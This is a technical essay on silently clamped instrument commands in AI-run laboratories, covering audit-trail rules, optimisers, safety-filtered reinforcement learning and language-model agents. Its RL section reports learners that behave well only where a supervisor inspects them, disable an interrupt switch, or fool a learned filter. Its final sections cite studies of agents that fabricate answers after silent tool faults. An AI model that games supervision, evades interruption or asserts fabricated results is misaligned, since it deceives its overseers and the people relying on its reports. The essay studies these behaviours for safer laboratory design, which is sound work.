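Sorted by requested temperature, the yields are 40, 45, 50, 50, 45 and 40 percent. The reaction seems to work best at about 125 °C and to get worse above that, and a straight-line fit has a slope of exactly zero. A record is false when it misreports what the instrument did, which can also happen when a command is refused but logged as a success. A clamp leaves a true record if the log includes both the requested and the actual temperature.

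### Whether sensor readings are enough

A defender of silent clamping could reply that a laboratory should rely on what its sensors measured, rather than what the agent requested. This works for temperature if the laboratory stores the readings with the run and whoever analyses the results uses them instead of the recipe. A thermometer in the reactor would read about 120 °C in all four of the later runs, and a graph of yield against those readings would have the correct slope.

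A silent clamp can go undetected when nothing measures the setting independently. Many liquid handlers have no sensor for the volume that reaches the vessel, so the best available figure may be the distance the plunger moved, or just the number in the command. If the log holds only the command, it won't show that 12 mL was clamped to 10 mL.

Ren and colleagues give an example in which an agent dispenses a liquid, weighs it on a balance, compares the weight with a target and adjusts the next volume. The weighing is an additional step, and a laboratory that skips it does not find out how much it dispensed. Even a final weight may not show which volume was clamped. If a clamp reduces 12 mL of solution A to 10 mL and leaves 6 mL of solution B unchanged, the final weight is 16 g instead of 18 g, assuming both liquids are as dense as water. The missing 2 g could belong to either solution unless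 the laboratory also weighed the vessel between the two additions.

Dosing rate has the same problem. A pump may report a flow calculated from its motor speed, which would not reveal a blocked tube. A thermometer can't replace a flow measurement, because good cooling can hold a reactor at 120 °C whether the reagent enters over one hour or nearly six, even though much more of it builds up in the shorter run. A laboratory can measure the flow by weighing the reagent bottle during the run. Otherwise, the applied setpoint is its best evidence of the dosing rate.

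### How laboratory data systems link requests to results

Software for AI-directed laboratories often keeps detailed records. PUDA, for example, gives each protocol run a unique identifier, which links the protocol, commands and resulting data in a local database. Its command log stores the step number, command name, machine, time and "payload", which contains the values sent.

In PUDA, a user can trace a yield back to the exact command behind it. But the command contains only the requested value, and PUDA records the actual setpoint only if the driver returns it. If a driver silently clamped a request for 150 °C, PUDA would still link the yield to 150 °C. Temperature readings sent during the run might reveal the difference, but PUDA's long-term message store keeps only selected events and data, so it may not keep them.

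PUDA can also calculate a hash of the project's data, a short code that changes if anyone alters a protocol, run or measurement. This helps a laboratory show that nobody edited its records afterwards. The hash does not detect an entry that was wrong when the software wrote it.

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the intended experiment from its execution. A scientist or agent writes a file specifying the desired materials, conditions and measurements, without commands for particular devices. Software checks the file against the equipment and the current state of the laboratory, converts it into device commands and records the resulting data. The team used the system for an ionic conductivity experiment in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan.

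This arrangement has the advantage of recording the request and the outcome separately, but one laboratory would also give the file to another to reproduce its work. Suppose the first laboratory shares a file that requests 150 °C and reports a yield of 50 percent, unaware that a driver clamped the temperature. A second laboratory, with a limit of 160 °C, runs the same file at the full 150 °C and obtains 65 percent. The result looks like a failed replication, even though both laboratories followed the file. The system's own checks should stop invalid actions before they run, so the risk comes mainly from clamps inside the devices and their drivers.

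What the record contains also depends on when the software writes it. Yang and colleagues note that many instruments have a separate query for whether an operation is complete. A log entry written before that query can contain the request, but not what the instrument eventually did.

### What data-integrity rules require

Drug manufacturers have to meet stricter record-keeping rules than most research laboratories. These rules don't apply to university chemists, but they show what regulators think is needed to trust a result.

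Under FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), data kept for current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) should be attributable, legible, recorded at the time, original or a true copy, and accurate. The guidance defines an audit trail as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record from which someone can reconstruct how an electronic record was created, modified or deleted. Companies should also design processes so that nobody can modify required data without leaving a record.

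A silent clamp can make a record inaccurate without breaking the rules on modification. If the filter changes 150 to 120 before the software saves anything, and the software then saves 150 as the reactor temperature, the entry is wrong from the start. It fails the accuracy requirement even though nobody modified a record, and even a perfect audit trail of later edits wouldn't help.

The rules on modification do apply if the software saves the requested 150 and later overwrites it with 120. Under the federal regulation on electronic records, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". The rule for nonclinical safety studies, in FindLaw's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study*, also requires a record of the reason for a change, its date and the person responsible. In that case, a log that keeps only the corrected setpoint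 would not comply.

The FDA guidance on aborted and incomplete chromatography injections offers a useful parallel for refused commands. A company should record these injections in the audit trail, then investigate and justify them, even if they produced no usable result.

Calling a silent clamp "falsification" suggests an intention to deceive, which a programmer who clamps a value usually doesn't have. But FDA requires manufacturers to investigate suspected falsification or alteration of required records regardless of intent. A laboratory that found its false plateau would also have to correct the data, whatever the programmer intended.

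The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) covers computer systems in drug manufacturing. Under it, companies should use a risk assessment to decide whether a system should automatically record every relevant change or deletion, and they should document the reason for each one. They should also consider parameter limits and error handling when testing a system. An obvious test is to send a value just outside a limit, which would show whether the system clamps it.

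The draft revision of *Annex 11* from PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectors, would require an audit trail to include who made a change, the old and new values, the time and the reason. If clamps were logged this way, the record would contain nearly everything a later user needs.

But the draft's audit trail covers "manual user interactions", and neither an agent's request nor a filter's correction is manual. The draft also calls for systems to alert users when they manually enter implausible critical data. Read literally, it would provide better protection when a person types 150 than when an agent sends it. A manufacturer could close part of the gap by having the filter raise an alarm whenever it clamps a value, because the draft requires an automatic log of all alarms.

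European regulators have not finished revising Annex 11, so the 2011 text remains current. The consultation ran from July to October 2025, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported that the drafting group had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to review. Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the revision as a work in progress on November 25, 2026.

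The companion draft, Annex 22, would go further and ban language models from critical manufacturing applications. Paris reports that many commenters want a risk-based approach instead. If the final version keeps the ban, how to record an agent's clamped request will mostly be an issue for research laboratories, which these rules don't cover.

### The smallest sufficient log entry

Recording both the requested value and the setpoint read back from the instrument would prevent the false plateau. A complete entry also needs the filter's decision, because if the reactor is already at its 120 °C limit, a request for 150 °C leaves it at 120 °C whether the filter clamps or refuses. The entry also needs the limit in force at the time, because limits change.

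The following entries cover a reactor whose setpoint was 80 °C when the request arrived:

| Field | Clamped | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Run and command | Run 17, command 3 | Run 17, command 3 |
| Caller and time | Agent A, 14:02:10 UTC | Agent A, 14:02:10 UTC |
| Setting and unit | Reactor temperature, °C | Reactor temperature, °C |
| Requested value | 150 | 150 |
| Decision and limit | Clamped, upper limit 120 | Refused, upper limit 120 |
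| Setpoint read back | 120 | 80 |

When a single setting is clamped and the log records the limit, the accepted value doesn't need its own field, since a value clamped at an upper limit of 120 must be 120. A filter that projects several settings together should log the accepted values separately, because the limits alone don't determine them. Some software already collects part of this information. An IVI driver, for example, can keep an optional list of coerced values.

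Measured values can stay in the sensor data under the same run number. Where no sensor exists, the software should leave the measured value blank. If it copies the setpoint there, a later user will mistake a command for a measurement. The table that pairs yields with conditions should use the measured value if there is one and the setpoint otherwise, with the requested value in a separate column.

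## What optimisers and learning controllers infer from clamped and refused commands

The third objection to silent clamping is that it can give an optimiser false data. A complete log helps people who read it later, but an optimiser chooses its next experiment from the values the software returns. If the software clamps a request for 150 °C to 120 °C and returns the yield paired with 150 °C, the optimiser plans from a false result. The amount of harm depends on the algorithm and on whether the software stores the requested or the actual value.

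### Integral windup in a heater controller

Control engineers faced a simple form of this problem long before AI agents. Many heater controllers add up the error between setpoint and temperature over time, so that a small but persistent error eventually produces a correction. If the heater is already at full power, the sum keeps growing with no effect on the heater, a problem called integral windup.

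Suppose a controller calculates the power, in percent, as

*u* = 5*e* + *I*

where *e* is the error in degrees and *I* is a running total that grows by 0.2*e* per minute. A vessel starts at 20 °C with a setpoint of 80 °C, full power warms it by 2 °C per minute, and no heat escapes. The controller begins by calculating 300 percent, which the heater clamps to 100.

The vessel reaches 80 °C after 30 minutes. The error is now zero, but the running total has grown to 180 percent, so the heater stays at full power. The calculated power doesn't fall below 100 percent until the vessel is at 94 °C, and the temperature peaks at about 104 °C.

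The usual remedy, called anti-windup, feeds the applied power back to the controller:

d*I*/d*t* = 0.2*e* + (*u*applied − *u*calculated)/*τ*

where *τ* is a time constant that the engineer chooses. When the heater delivers what the controller calculated, the extra term is zero. When the heater clamps the value, the term pulls the running total down.

A cruder version freezes the total whenever the two powers differ. In the example, the controller then starts to reduce the power at 60 °C, and the vessel peaks at about 84 °C. The heater clamps the power in both cases, so the 20-degree difference comes entirely from whether the controller uses the applied value.

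### Bayesian optimisation after a request for 150 °C

An optimiser for chemistry experiments may have only a few dozen runs. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose each new run well. A surrogate model fitted to those results predicts the outcome of every possible experiment, with an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the optimiser requests the experiment with the highest score.

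The reaction that produced the false plateau yields 40 percent at 100 °C, 45 percent at 110 °C and 50 percent at 120 °C, and would yield 65 percent at 150 °C. The optimiser has the first three results and is allowed to search from 100 to 150 °C, but the filter's limit is 120 °C.

The following calculation uses a Gaussian process, a common surrogate model in which nearby temperatures have similar yields. The correlation between two temperatures *d* degrees apart is exp(−*d*²/800). Before any data, the model predicts 45 percent everywhere with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measurement has an error of 1 point. The acquisition function is

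score(*T*) = *μ*(*T*) + 2*σ*(*T*)

where *μ* is the predicted yield and *σ* its standard deviation. At 120 °C, where the model has data, the score is about 52. At 150 °C the prediction is only 48.5 percent, but its standard deviation is 8.8 points, so the score is 66, the highest in the range. The optimiser therefore requests 150 °C.

| What the software reports back | Predicted yield at 150 °C | Standard deviation | Next request |
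|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped; 50% filed under 150 °C | 50.0% | 1.0 points | About 135 °C |
| Clamped; 50% filed under 120 °C | 48.6% | 8.7 points | 150 °C |
| Refused; no data | 48.5% | 8.8 points | 150 °C |

If the software records the result under the requested temperature, the model predicts with high confidence a yield 15 points below the true one. The optimiser then requests about 135 °C, the filter clamps that too, and the result adds another point to the plateau.

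Filing the result under 120 °C keeps the data accurate, but the optimiser still wastes runs because its search range is wrong. Another measurement at 120 °C gives almost no information about 150 °C, so the score at 150 °C stays at 66 and the optimiser requests that temperature again. Even an unlimited number of runs at 120 °C would leave the standard deviation at 150 °C near 8.7 points.

A refusal without a stated limit has the same effect, except that no reagent enters the reactor. The model has no new data, so the same calculation gives the same answer, and the optimiser keeps requesting 150 °C until something else intervenes. An optimiser whose search includes some randomness might request 149.6 °C instead, but the campaign still makes no progress.

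### Giving the optimiser something to learn from a refusal

A programmer can break the loop by entering an invented result for each refusal, but the choice of number matters. If the software records a yield of zero at 150 °C, the predicted yield at 130 °C falls from 52 to 39 percent, because the model predicts similar yields at nearby temperatures. This does little damage if the limit is 120 °C, but if the limit is 145 °C, the lower predictions would steer the optimiser away from permitted temperatures with good yields.

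If the software instead records the worst yield so far, 40 percent, the prediction at 130 °C falls only to about 50 percent, and the optimiser next tries a temperature near 130 °C. The record still contains an experiment that never happened, so the software should mark such entries as placeholders and keep them out of the table of results.

Another option is a separate model that predicts whether the filter will accept a request. This keeps refusals out of the yield data and suits boundaries that nobody knows in advance, such as when a mixture will solidify in the tubing. For a fixed limit between 120 and 150 °C, an algorithm that halved the interval with each request would need five requests to locate the limit to within a degree, but only one if the refusal included the words "above the limit of 120".

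Once the optimiser has the limit, the simplest remedy is to narrow its search range. In the example, the highest score between 100 and 120 °C is at 120 °C, and the optimiser can then search other settings.

If the filter must keep clamping, the programmer can also build the clamp into the surrogate model. The model then replaces every temperature above 120 °C with 120 °C before it calculates a correlation. Requests for 120, 130 and 150 °C become the same experiment, so the uncertainty at 150 °C falls to that at 120 °C and the optimiser no longer favours the higher temperature. The same method works for rounding if the model uses the values the instrument can store. The method requires an exact copy of the filter's rule, updated whenever the rule changes.

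### Repairing or redrawing candidates in evolutionary search

Evolution strategies draw a group of candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, test them, and move the distribution towards the best ones. When a candidate is out of bounds, the software can either clamp it or discard it and draw another. The second option corresponds to a refusal followed by a new request.

Suppose the distribution is centred on 115 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, the limit is 120 °C, and the yield rises with temperature. About 31 percent of the candidates exceed the limit. Clamping sets them all to 120 °C, where they tie for the best yield and survive selection.

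The next step depends on whether the algorithm keeps the requested or the applied temperatures. If it keeps the requested temperatures, the survivors average 126 °C and the distribution's centre moves above the limit. With the same spread, 74 percent of the next group would exceed the limit and give identical results. If it keeps the applied temperatures, every survivor has the value 120 °C. An algorithm that estimates its new spread from the survivors would get zero and stop exploring.

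Redrawing avoids both problems but has its own bias. The accepted candidates average about 110 °C, so the search tends to stay away from the limit, where the best yield may be. The number of draws per accepted candidate also rises steeply with the number of settings, from about 1.4 for one setting to about 40 for ten independent settings with the same odds. That is acceptable if each draw takes a millisecond of computing, but much less so if each one goes through an agent and a laboratory server.

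Learning controllers for robots and vehicles use both approaches. Krasowski and colleagues describe a system by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the learner submits a ranked list of actions and the filter executes the highest-ranked safe one. In another, by Shao and colleagues, the filter samples random actions near the unsafe one and executes the closest safe one. A laboratory could easily adopt the ranked list. An agent that requests 150 °C could list 120 °C with a longer dosing time as its second choice, so the filter would not have to generate a substitute experiment.

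### Action aliasing in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning controller has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Many such controllers also train a "critic", a second model that estimates the total reward that will follow from an action. These controllers then adjust their policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

Action aliasing, the mapping of many unsafe actions to one safe action, interferes with this adjustment. Under a clamp at 120 °C, requests for 121 °C and 150 °C produce the same experiment and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues prove that an accurate critic must then give them the same value, and call the result a "flat-lining critic". For a policy that gives one definite action in each state, the direction of improvement is the average of

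(change in action per change in policy) × (change in value per change in action)

The critic's output is constant beyond the limit, so the second factor is zero in the direction of the clamp. The controller therefore gets no signal to lower its request from 150 °C, even if the best temperature is 110 °C.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated four-rotor drone. They trained a critic for one state of the drone, then took 50 steps to improve the action. Without a filter, the action reached the best safe choice. With a filter the learner could not observe, the action stayed outside the safe region, and its projection onto that region was not the best safe action.

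### Placing the filter in the environment or in the policy

The experiment with the hidden filter corresponds to a silent clamp. The learner sends a request and receives a reward, but isn't told which action was executed. Markgraf and colleagues call this "safe environment" learning, because the learner treats the filter as part of the environment. The alternative is "safe policy" learning, which treats the filter as the last stage of the policy. The critic then learns only about safe actions, and the learner calculates how a change in its request would change the filter's output.

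Giving the learner access to the filter may not help. Above 120 °C, a small change in the request doesn't change the clamped output, so the first factor in the product is zero instead of the second. The filter itself causes this zero, so it never goes away, whereas an imperfect critic may still have a slight slope that happens to help.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same in both arrangements. Every training step is also identical for one family of algorithms, which sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of states. They compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The results below are for TD3, which uses a deterministic policy, with seven training runs per entry. Returns (total rewards) are negative,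 so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Environment, with penalty | Policy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without further changes, the hidden filter did better on three of the four tasks. This is the strongest result in this literature in favour of silent correction, since a learner with thousands of trials can adapt to an undisclosed clamp.

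The last two columns show what happens when the learner also gets information about the size of each correction. In the environment version, the software subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = *w* × (request − applied value)²

where *w* is a weight. With a limit of 120 °C, a request for 121 °C costs *w* and a request for 150 °C costs 900*w*, so the penalty restores the distinction that clamping removed. It is, in effect, a notice in numerical form. The policy version uses either a similar term or a second critic that predicts future penalties.

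On the quadrotor, the heaviest penalty reduced the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return. But the penalty can also distract the agent from the task. On the pendulum, the same weight worsened the TD3 return from −11.5 to −45.5. The table shows the best of four weights for each task, chosen after the results were known, and results vary widely between runs, so small differences are weak evidence. The remedies in the policy helped on all four tasks, but training took about 3 to 12 times as long.

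### Which action to store

After each step, a learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If a filter changed the action, the software has to choose which action goes into that record. Krasowski and colleagues tested four choices in their 2023 benchmark:

- the requested action, with the reward that the executed action earned
- the requested action, with a penalty for the correction
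- the executed action, with its reward
- both the penalised request and the executed action, as two records

The experiments ran five algorithms from ten random starting points each, on a pendulum and a quadrotor. All the filtered learners stayed safe throughout, while the unfiltered ones still broke the limits after training had settled.

Storing the requested action with a penalty worked best on the quadrotor, for both projection and replacement by a random safe action. On average, it also beat the unfiltered learners. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes actions more, so the stored action is one the policy would rarely have chosen.

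This matters most for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy produced the data. On the pendulum with projection, a version of PPO that chose from a fixed list of actions averaged a reward of −0.52 when it stored the executed action, and the filter still altered 28 percent of its actions after training. When it stored the requested action, its average reward was −0.15 and the filter altered 3 percent of its actions. TD3, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from data produced by other policies, averaged −0.07 with no interventions when it stored the executed action.

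The value the instrument applied is therefore the wrong input for some algorithms. PPO, for example, needs the requested action because it estimates how its own requests lead to rewards. This doesn't justify a false log, since the laboratory's record can keep both values while the software gives PPO the requested one. Every algorithm is forced to use the requested value if the driver returns only "OK", or the applied value if the driver overwrites the request.

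The benchmark also compared ways of correcting unsafe actions. On average across the five algorithms on the quadrotor, replacing them with random safe actions earned more reward than projection or masking, and needed fewer interventions. One likely reason is that projection moves every unsafe request to the edge of the safe region, so the learner tries the edge far more often than the interior. Krasowski and colleagues also found that a few projections in a row could leave very few safe actions for the next step. They caution that two balancing tasks aren't enough to show which method is best. A drawback of random replacement in a laboratory is that each replaced action could use up a sample on an experiment that no one chose.

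### Learning to rely on the filter

A controller that trains with a safety filter can come to depend on it. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO controllers to fly a simulated drone along a figure-eight. The permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the figure, so tracking the figure perfectly would have required leaving the area. Some controllers trained without a filter. Others trained with one, were penalised in proportion to the square of each correction it made, and started every practice flight from a state that the filter could keep safe.

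| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

The maximum return was 250. Adding a filter after training reduced the first controller's return by about a tenth, because it had trained without the limits and kept sending requests that exceeded them. The controller trained with the filter and a correction penalty weight of 1 performed best with the filter in place, but its return fell to 31 without it, because it had learned to send requests that worked only after correction. Making the penalty ten times heavier removed most of this dependence and lowered performance slightly.

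The filter's clearer benefit was safety during training, and its advantage in return was modest. In flights with a real drone, the best controller trained with the filter had a return of 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for one trained with a simple penalty for breaking limits and 264 for one trained with neither.

An agent tuned on a reactor that clamps at 120 °C could develop the same dependence. It might learn to request 150 °C to get the maximum temperature, because the clamp always lowers the request to 120 °C without a penalty. On another reactor with a limit of 160 °C, the same request would run the reaction at 150 °C. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept the dependence where the filter always stays in place, but a laboratory that moves agents between instruments can't assume it will.

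### How different algorithms respond to modified actions

Whether a learner ignores a filter, adapts to it or tries to defeat it depends partly on the mathematics of the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the standard model of reinforcement learning to study this. In the standard model, a policy π chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*), and the environment executes it. In their "modified-action Markov decision process", the environment executes *a* with probability

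*P*A(*a* | π, *s*)

which can depend on the whole policy. A clamp is a simple case in which all the probability that π gives to temperatures above 120 °C moves to 120 °C. A supervisor who inspects the policy before allowing it to act is a more complicated one.

Langlois and Everitt derived what four algorithms learn in the long run when their actions can be modified. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the value of the best next action. This calculation assumes that the best next action will be executed, so Q-learning learns the policy that would be optimal if its actions were never modified. Sarsa uses the next action instead of the best one, and has two versions. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the next action that the policy chooses, so it also ignores modifications. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that the environment executes, so it accounts for future modifications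 but not for the modification of its current action. Evolution strategies use only the total reward of a whole policy, so they exploit any way around the modification if doing so increases that reward.

Their main experiment let the learner choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In either case, it could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation and stopped the learner if the policy exploited the flaw. The learner earned 2 points for doing the real task honestly and lost 3 points if it was stopped.

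| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour on the real task | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit; the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit; the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 3 |

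For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended the same way. The evolution strategy got the highest score because its policy behaved well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. By the same reasoning, an optimiser that keeps requesting 150 °C is a nuisance but shows the operator where the limit is affecting the search.

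Ignoring modifications is sometimes a disadvantage. In a second test, a learner could disable a switch that let a supervisor interrupt it. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the opposite in both tests. In a laboratory, a worn valve that delivers less than the requested flow resembles the whisky, and the safety filter resembles the switch. The learner should adapt to the valve and leave the filter alone, but an algorithm that receives both as unexplained changes to its actions can't treat them differently.

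The designer can separate them by choosing what the learner observes. The predictions for Q-learning assume that it observes the executed action and updates the value of that action, so they apply to a clamp that the software reports. If the learner stores the requested action instead, any change to that action becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt point out that storing the requested action would have solved the whisky problem. A silent clamp makes Q-learning adapt to the safety filter whether or not the designer wants that.

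The proof for Q-learning also requires the environment to keep executing every action. A hard clamp violates this requirement because it prevents any run at 150 °C. If the learner starts with a high estimate for 150 °C and updates only the estimates for executed actions, that estimate never changes and the learner keeps requesting 150 °C. Bayesian optimisation gets stuck in the same loop when the software records each result at 120 °C but leaves the search range unchanged.

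*Discovering Agents* (2022), a later analysis of cause and effect in AI systems, differs by separating a single decision from the rule that produces it. The decision can't depend on how the override will turn out, but the choice of rule can depend on how overrides work in general, and ignoring that knowledge usually gives a worse rule. A learner that maximises reward therefore has a reason to work out how the filter behaves, even if no reply mentions the filter. Leaving clamps unreported slows this learning but doesn't prevent it. In an earlier project by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Langlois and Everitt, the learner found inputs that fooled a filter that was itself a trained model. A fixed numerical limit leaves less room for that, although a learner could still look for a permitted combination of settings, such as one with a faster feed, that makes the mixture hotter than the setpoint.

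## What a language-model agent believes was run

An optimiser fits a curve to a false result, while a language-model agent also explains the result in words and acts on the explanation. The agent has no direct view of the reactor, so most of its information about an experiment comes from the commands it has written and the replies it has received. If the filter silently clamps a request for 150 °C to 120 °C, the agent's text contains "set temperature, 150" followed by "OK", but not the number 120.

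### From "OK" to a wrong explanation

Suppose the agent has measured yields of 40, 45 and 50 percent at 100, 110 and 120 °C. It requests 150 °C with one hour of dosing and expects about 65 percent, but gets 50. To explain the 15-point shortfall, the agent might propose that the product broke down in the heat, the catalyst lost its activity, or some of the starting material evaporated. All of these happen in real reactions, so a chemist who read the agent's notes would find nothing odd in them.

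If the agent decides that the product breaks down, it might sensibly try to spend less time at high temperature, so it requests 150 °C again and shortens the dosing from 60 to 45 minutes. A careful agent would first check how much unreacted reagent this leaves in the vessel. With the illustrative reaction rates used earlier, 22 percent would be unreacted at 150 °C, and the mixture would reach 183 °C if the cooling failed, which is below the 190 °C at which it decomposes. But the filter clamps the temperature to 120 °C again, so this calculation, though correct for 150 °C, doesn't apply to the actual run. At 120 °C, 69 percent is unreacted, and the mixture would reach about 224 °C if the cooling failed, which is above the decomposition temperature.

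The agent's written report might then conclude that the yield stops rising above 120 °C because the product decomposes. This chemical explanation makes the false plateau more convincing than the data alone would.

Agents already change experiments because of patterns like this. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that an agent at Carnegie Mellon University rejected a dose-response curve because the response had saturated at high concentrations. Without any human input, the agent discarded the plate and repeated the test with the top concentration cut from 200 to 100 µg/mL, and the second curve was good. If a liquid handler had silently clamped the largest volumes instead, the strongest doses would all have been equal and the curve would also have levelled off. By the same reasoning, the agent would then have used a second plate because of a software limit.

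### What the thermometer adds

The agent could read the thermometer before it interprets the yield. It would find a steady 120 °C and compare that with the 150 °C setpoint it believes is in force. A lasting shortfall of 30 degrees usually indicates an equipment problem, such as a weak heater or a badly placed thermometer.

The agent might try to make up the difference by requesting 180 °C. The filter clamps this to 120 °C as well, so the temperature doesn't change, which seems to confirm that the heater is at its maximum. The agent might then stop the campaign and ask for a repair. Or it might decide that the thermometer reads 30 degrees too low and correct later readings, so that a run at 100 °C is recorded as 130 °C.

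Reading back the setpoint rules out most of these mistakes. If the setpoint and the thermometer both show 120 °C, the heater works and something has changed the setpoint. The agent still doesn't know whether a limit, a colleague or another program changed it.

| What the agent has read | Likely explanation | Likely next step | Likely sentence in its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK" and the yield | The product breaks down at 150 °C | 150 °C with faster dosing | "The yield levels off above 120 °C" |
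| Also the thermometer, at 120 °C | The heater is too weak | Request 180 °C, or ask for a repair | "The reactor can't reach 150 °C" |
| Also the setpoint, at 120 °C | Something lowered the setpoint | Look for a limit | "The run took place at 120 °C, for unknown reasons" |
| "Requested 150, applied 120" | The limit is 120 °C | Redesign the experiment for 120 °C | "The yield at 120 °C was 50 percent; 150 °C is untested" |

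These reactions to the example are plausible but hypothetical. A capable agent might suspect a limit as soon as it sees a steady 120 °C. But it would see that only if it decided to read the instrument, and the "OK" reply gives it no reason to.

### Experiments on tools that fail without an error

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how language models respond when a tool returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The researchers gave five models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which had changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the correct answer. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it, and their accuracy fell by up to 47 percent compared with working without the calculator. With step-by-step reasoning, a warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to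 81 percent.

Newer agents do better, but they still notice an error message far more reliably than a wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, the software caused one fault partway through the task. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. In the silent fault, the tool returned a value of the right kind with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent (changing 150 to 120 would be a 20 percent error).

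The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error and 58.8 percent of trials with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where nothing was wrong, so some apparent detections of silent errors may have been false alarms. Kraishan concludes that agents mostly react to error messages and often fail to question a returned value that looks normal.

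An agent that misses a silent fault may confidently state a falsehood. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on tasks with real files and databases, and graded their answers against the correct ones. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Of the 2,100 runs with faults, 17.3 percent ended in a fabricated answer, one that asserted a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The rate was 38.3 percent for faults that returned incomplete data as an ordinary success.

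One of their experiments comes close to comparing a silent clamp with a refusal. The fault occurred at the same point in the same task, and only the reply differed.

| Reply from the tool | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial result | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

After a denial, agents fabricated less than half as often as after a partial result and gave more correct answers, because the tasks had another route to the data and the denial gave the agents a reason to look for it. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 percent of runs after a partial result and never after a denial, while the small Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37 percent after a partial result and 33 percent after a denial.

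Kaynar and colleagues call the cause "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it arrives and builds on it. In 91 percent of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Most of the agents that fabricated had not noticed the fault.

Models often accept a tool's false output even when they can work out the right answer themselves. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and altered the tools' outputs. The models repeated plausible false content from web searches in 68.0 percent of cases, from another AI agent's summaries in 40.1 percent, and from a program that did arithmetic in 35.5 percent. They could solve most of the arithmetic problems without the program, but they still adopted its wrong number on about a third of the problems they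 had solved alone.

The agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. They also accepted false content more often when the subject was less familiar, such as papers published after their training. A chemist usually gives an agent a new reaction because nobody knows the answer, so the agent will have little basis for noticing a wrong temperature.

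These studies did not test the latest models, whose error rates may be lower. But Yang and colleagues ran the search test on four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and each adopted the plausible false answers about half the time. The benefit of longer reasoning is also uncertain. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, removing step-by-step reasoning raised the fabrication rate from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. In Kraishan's trials, however, models built for extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts.

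### How well the results apply to a clamped instrument

None of these experiments put an agent in charge of laboratory equipment and compared clamping with refusal. Their evidence comes from files, searches and calculations. A direct test could give the same agents a simulated reactor under each rule and count the false statements in their reports.

A silent clamp is in one respect harder to notice than the faults in these studies. A corrupted reply contains a wrong value, which a model can compare with what it expected. After a clamp, the agent reads "OK", just as it would have if the reactor had accepted 150 °C. Even a more capable model can't detect the clamp from that reply, although it may be more likely to check the instrument.

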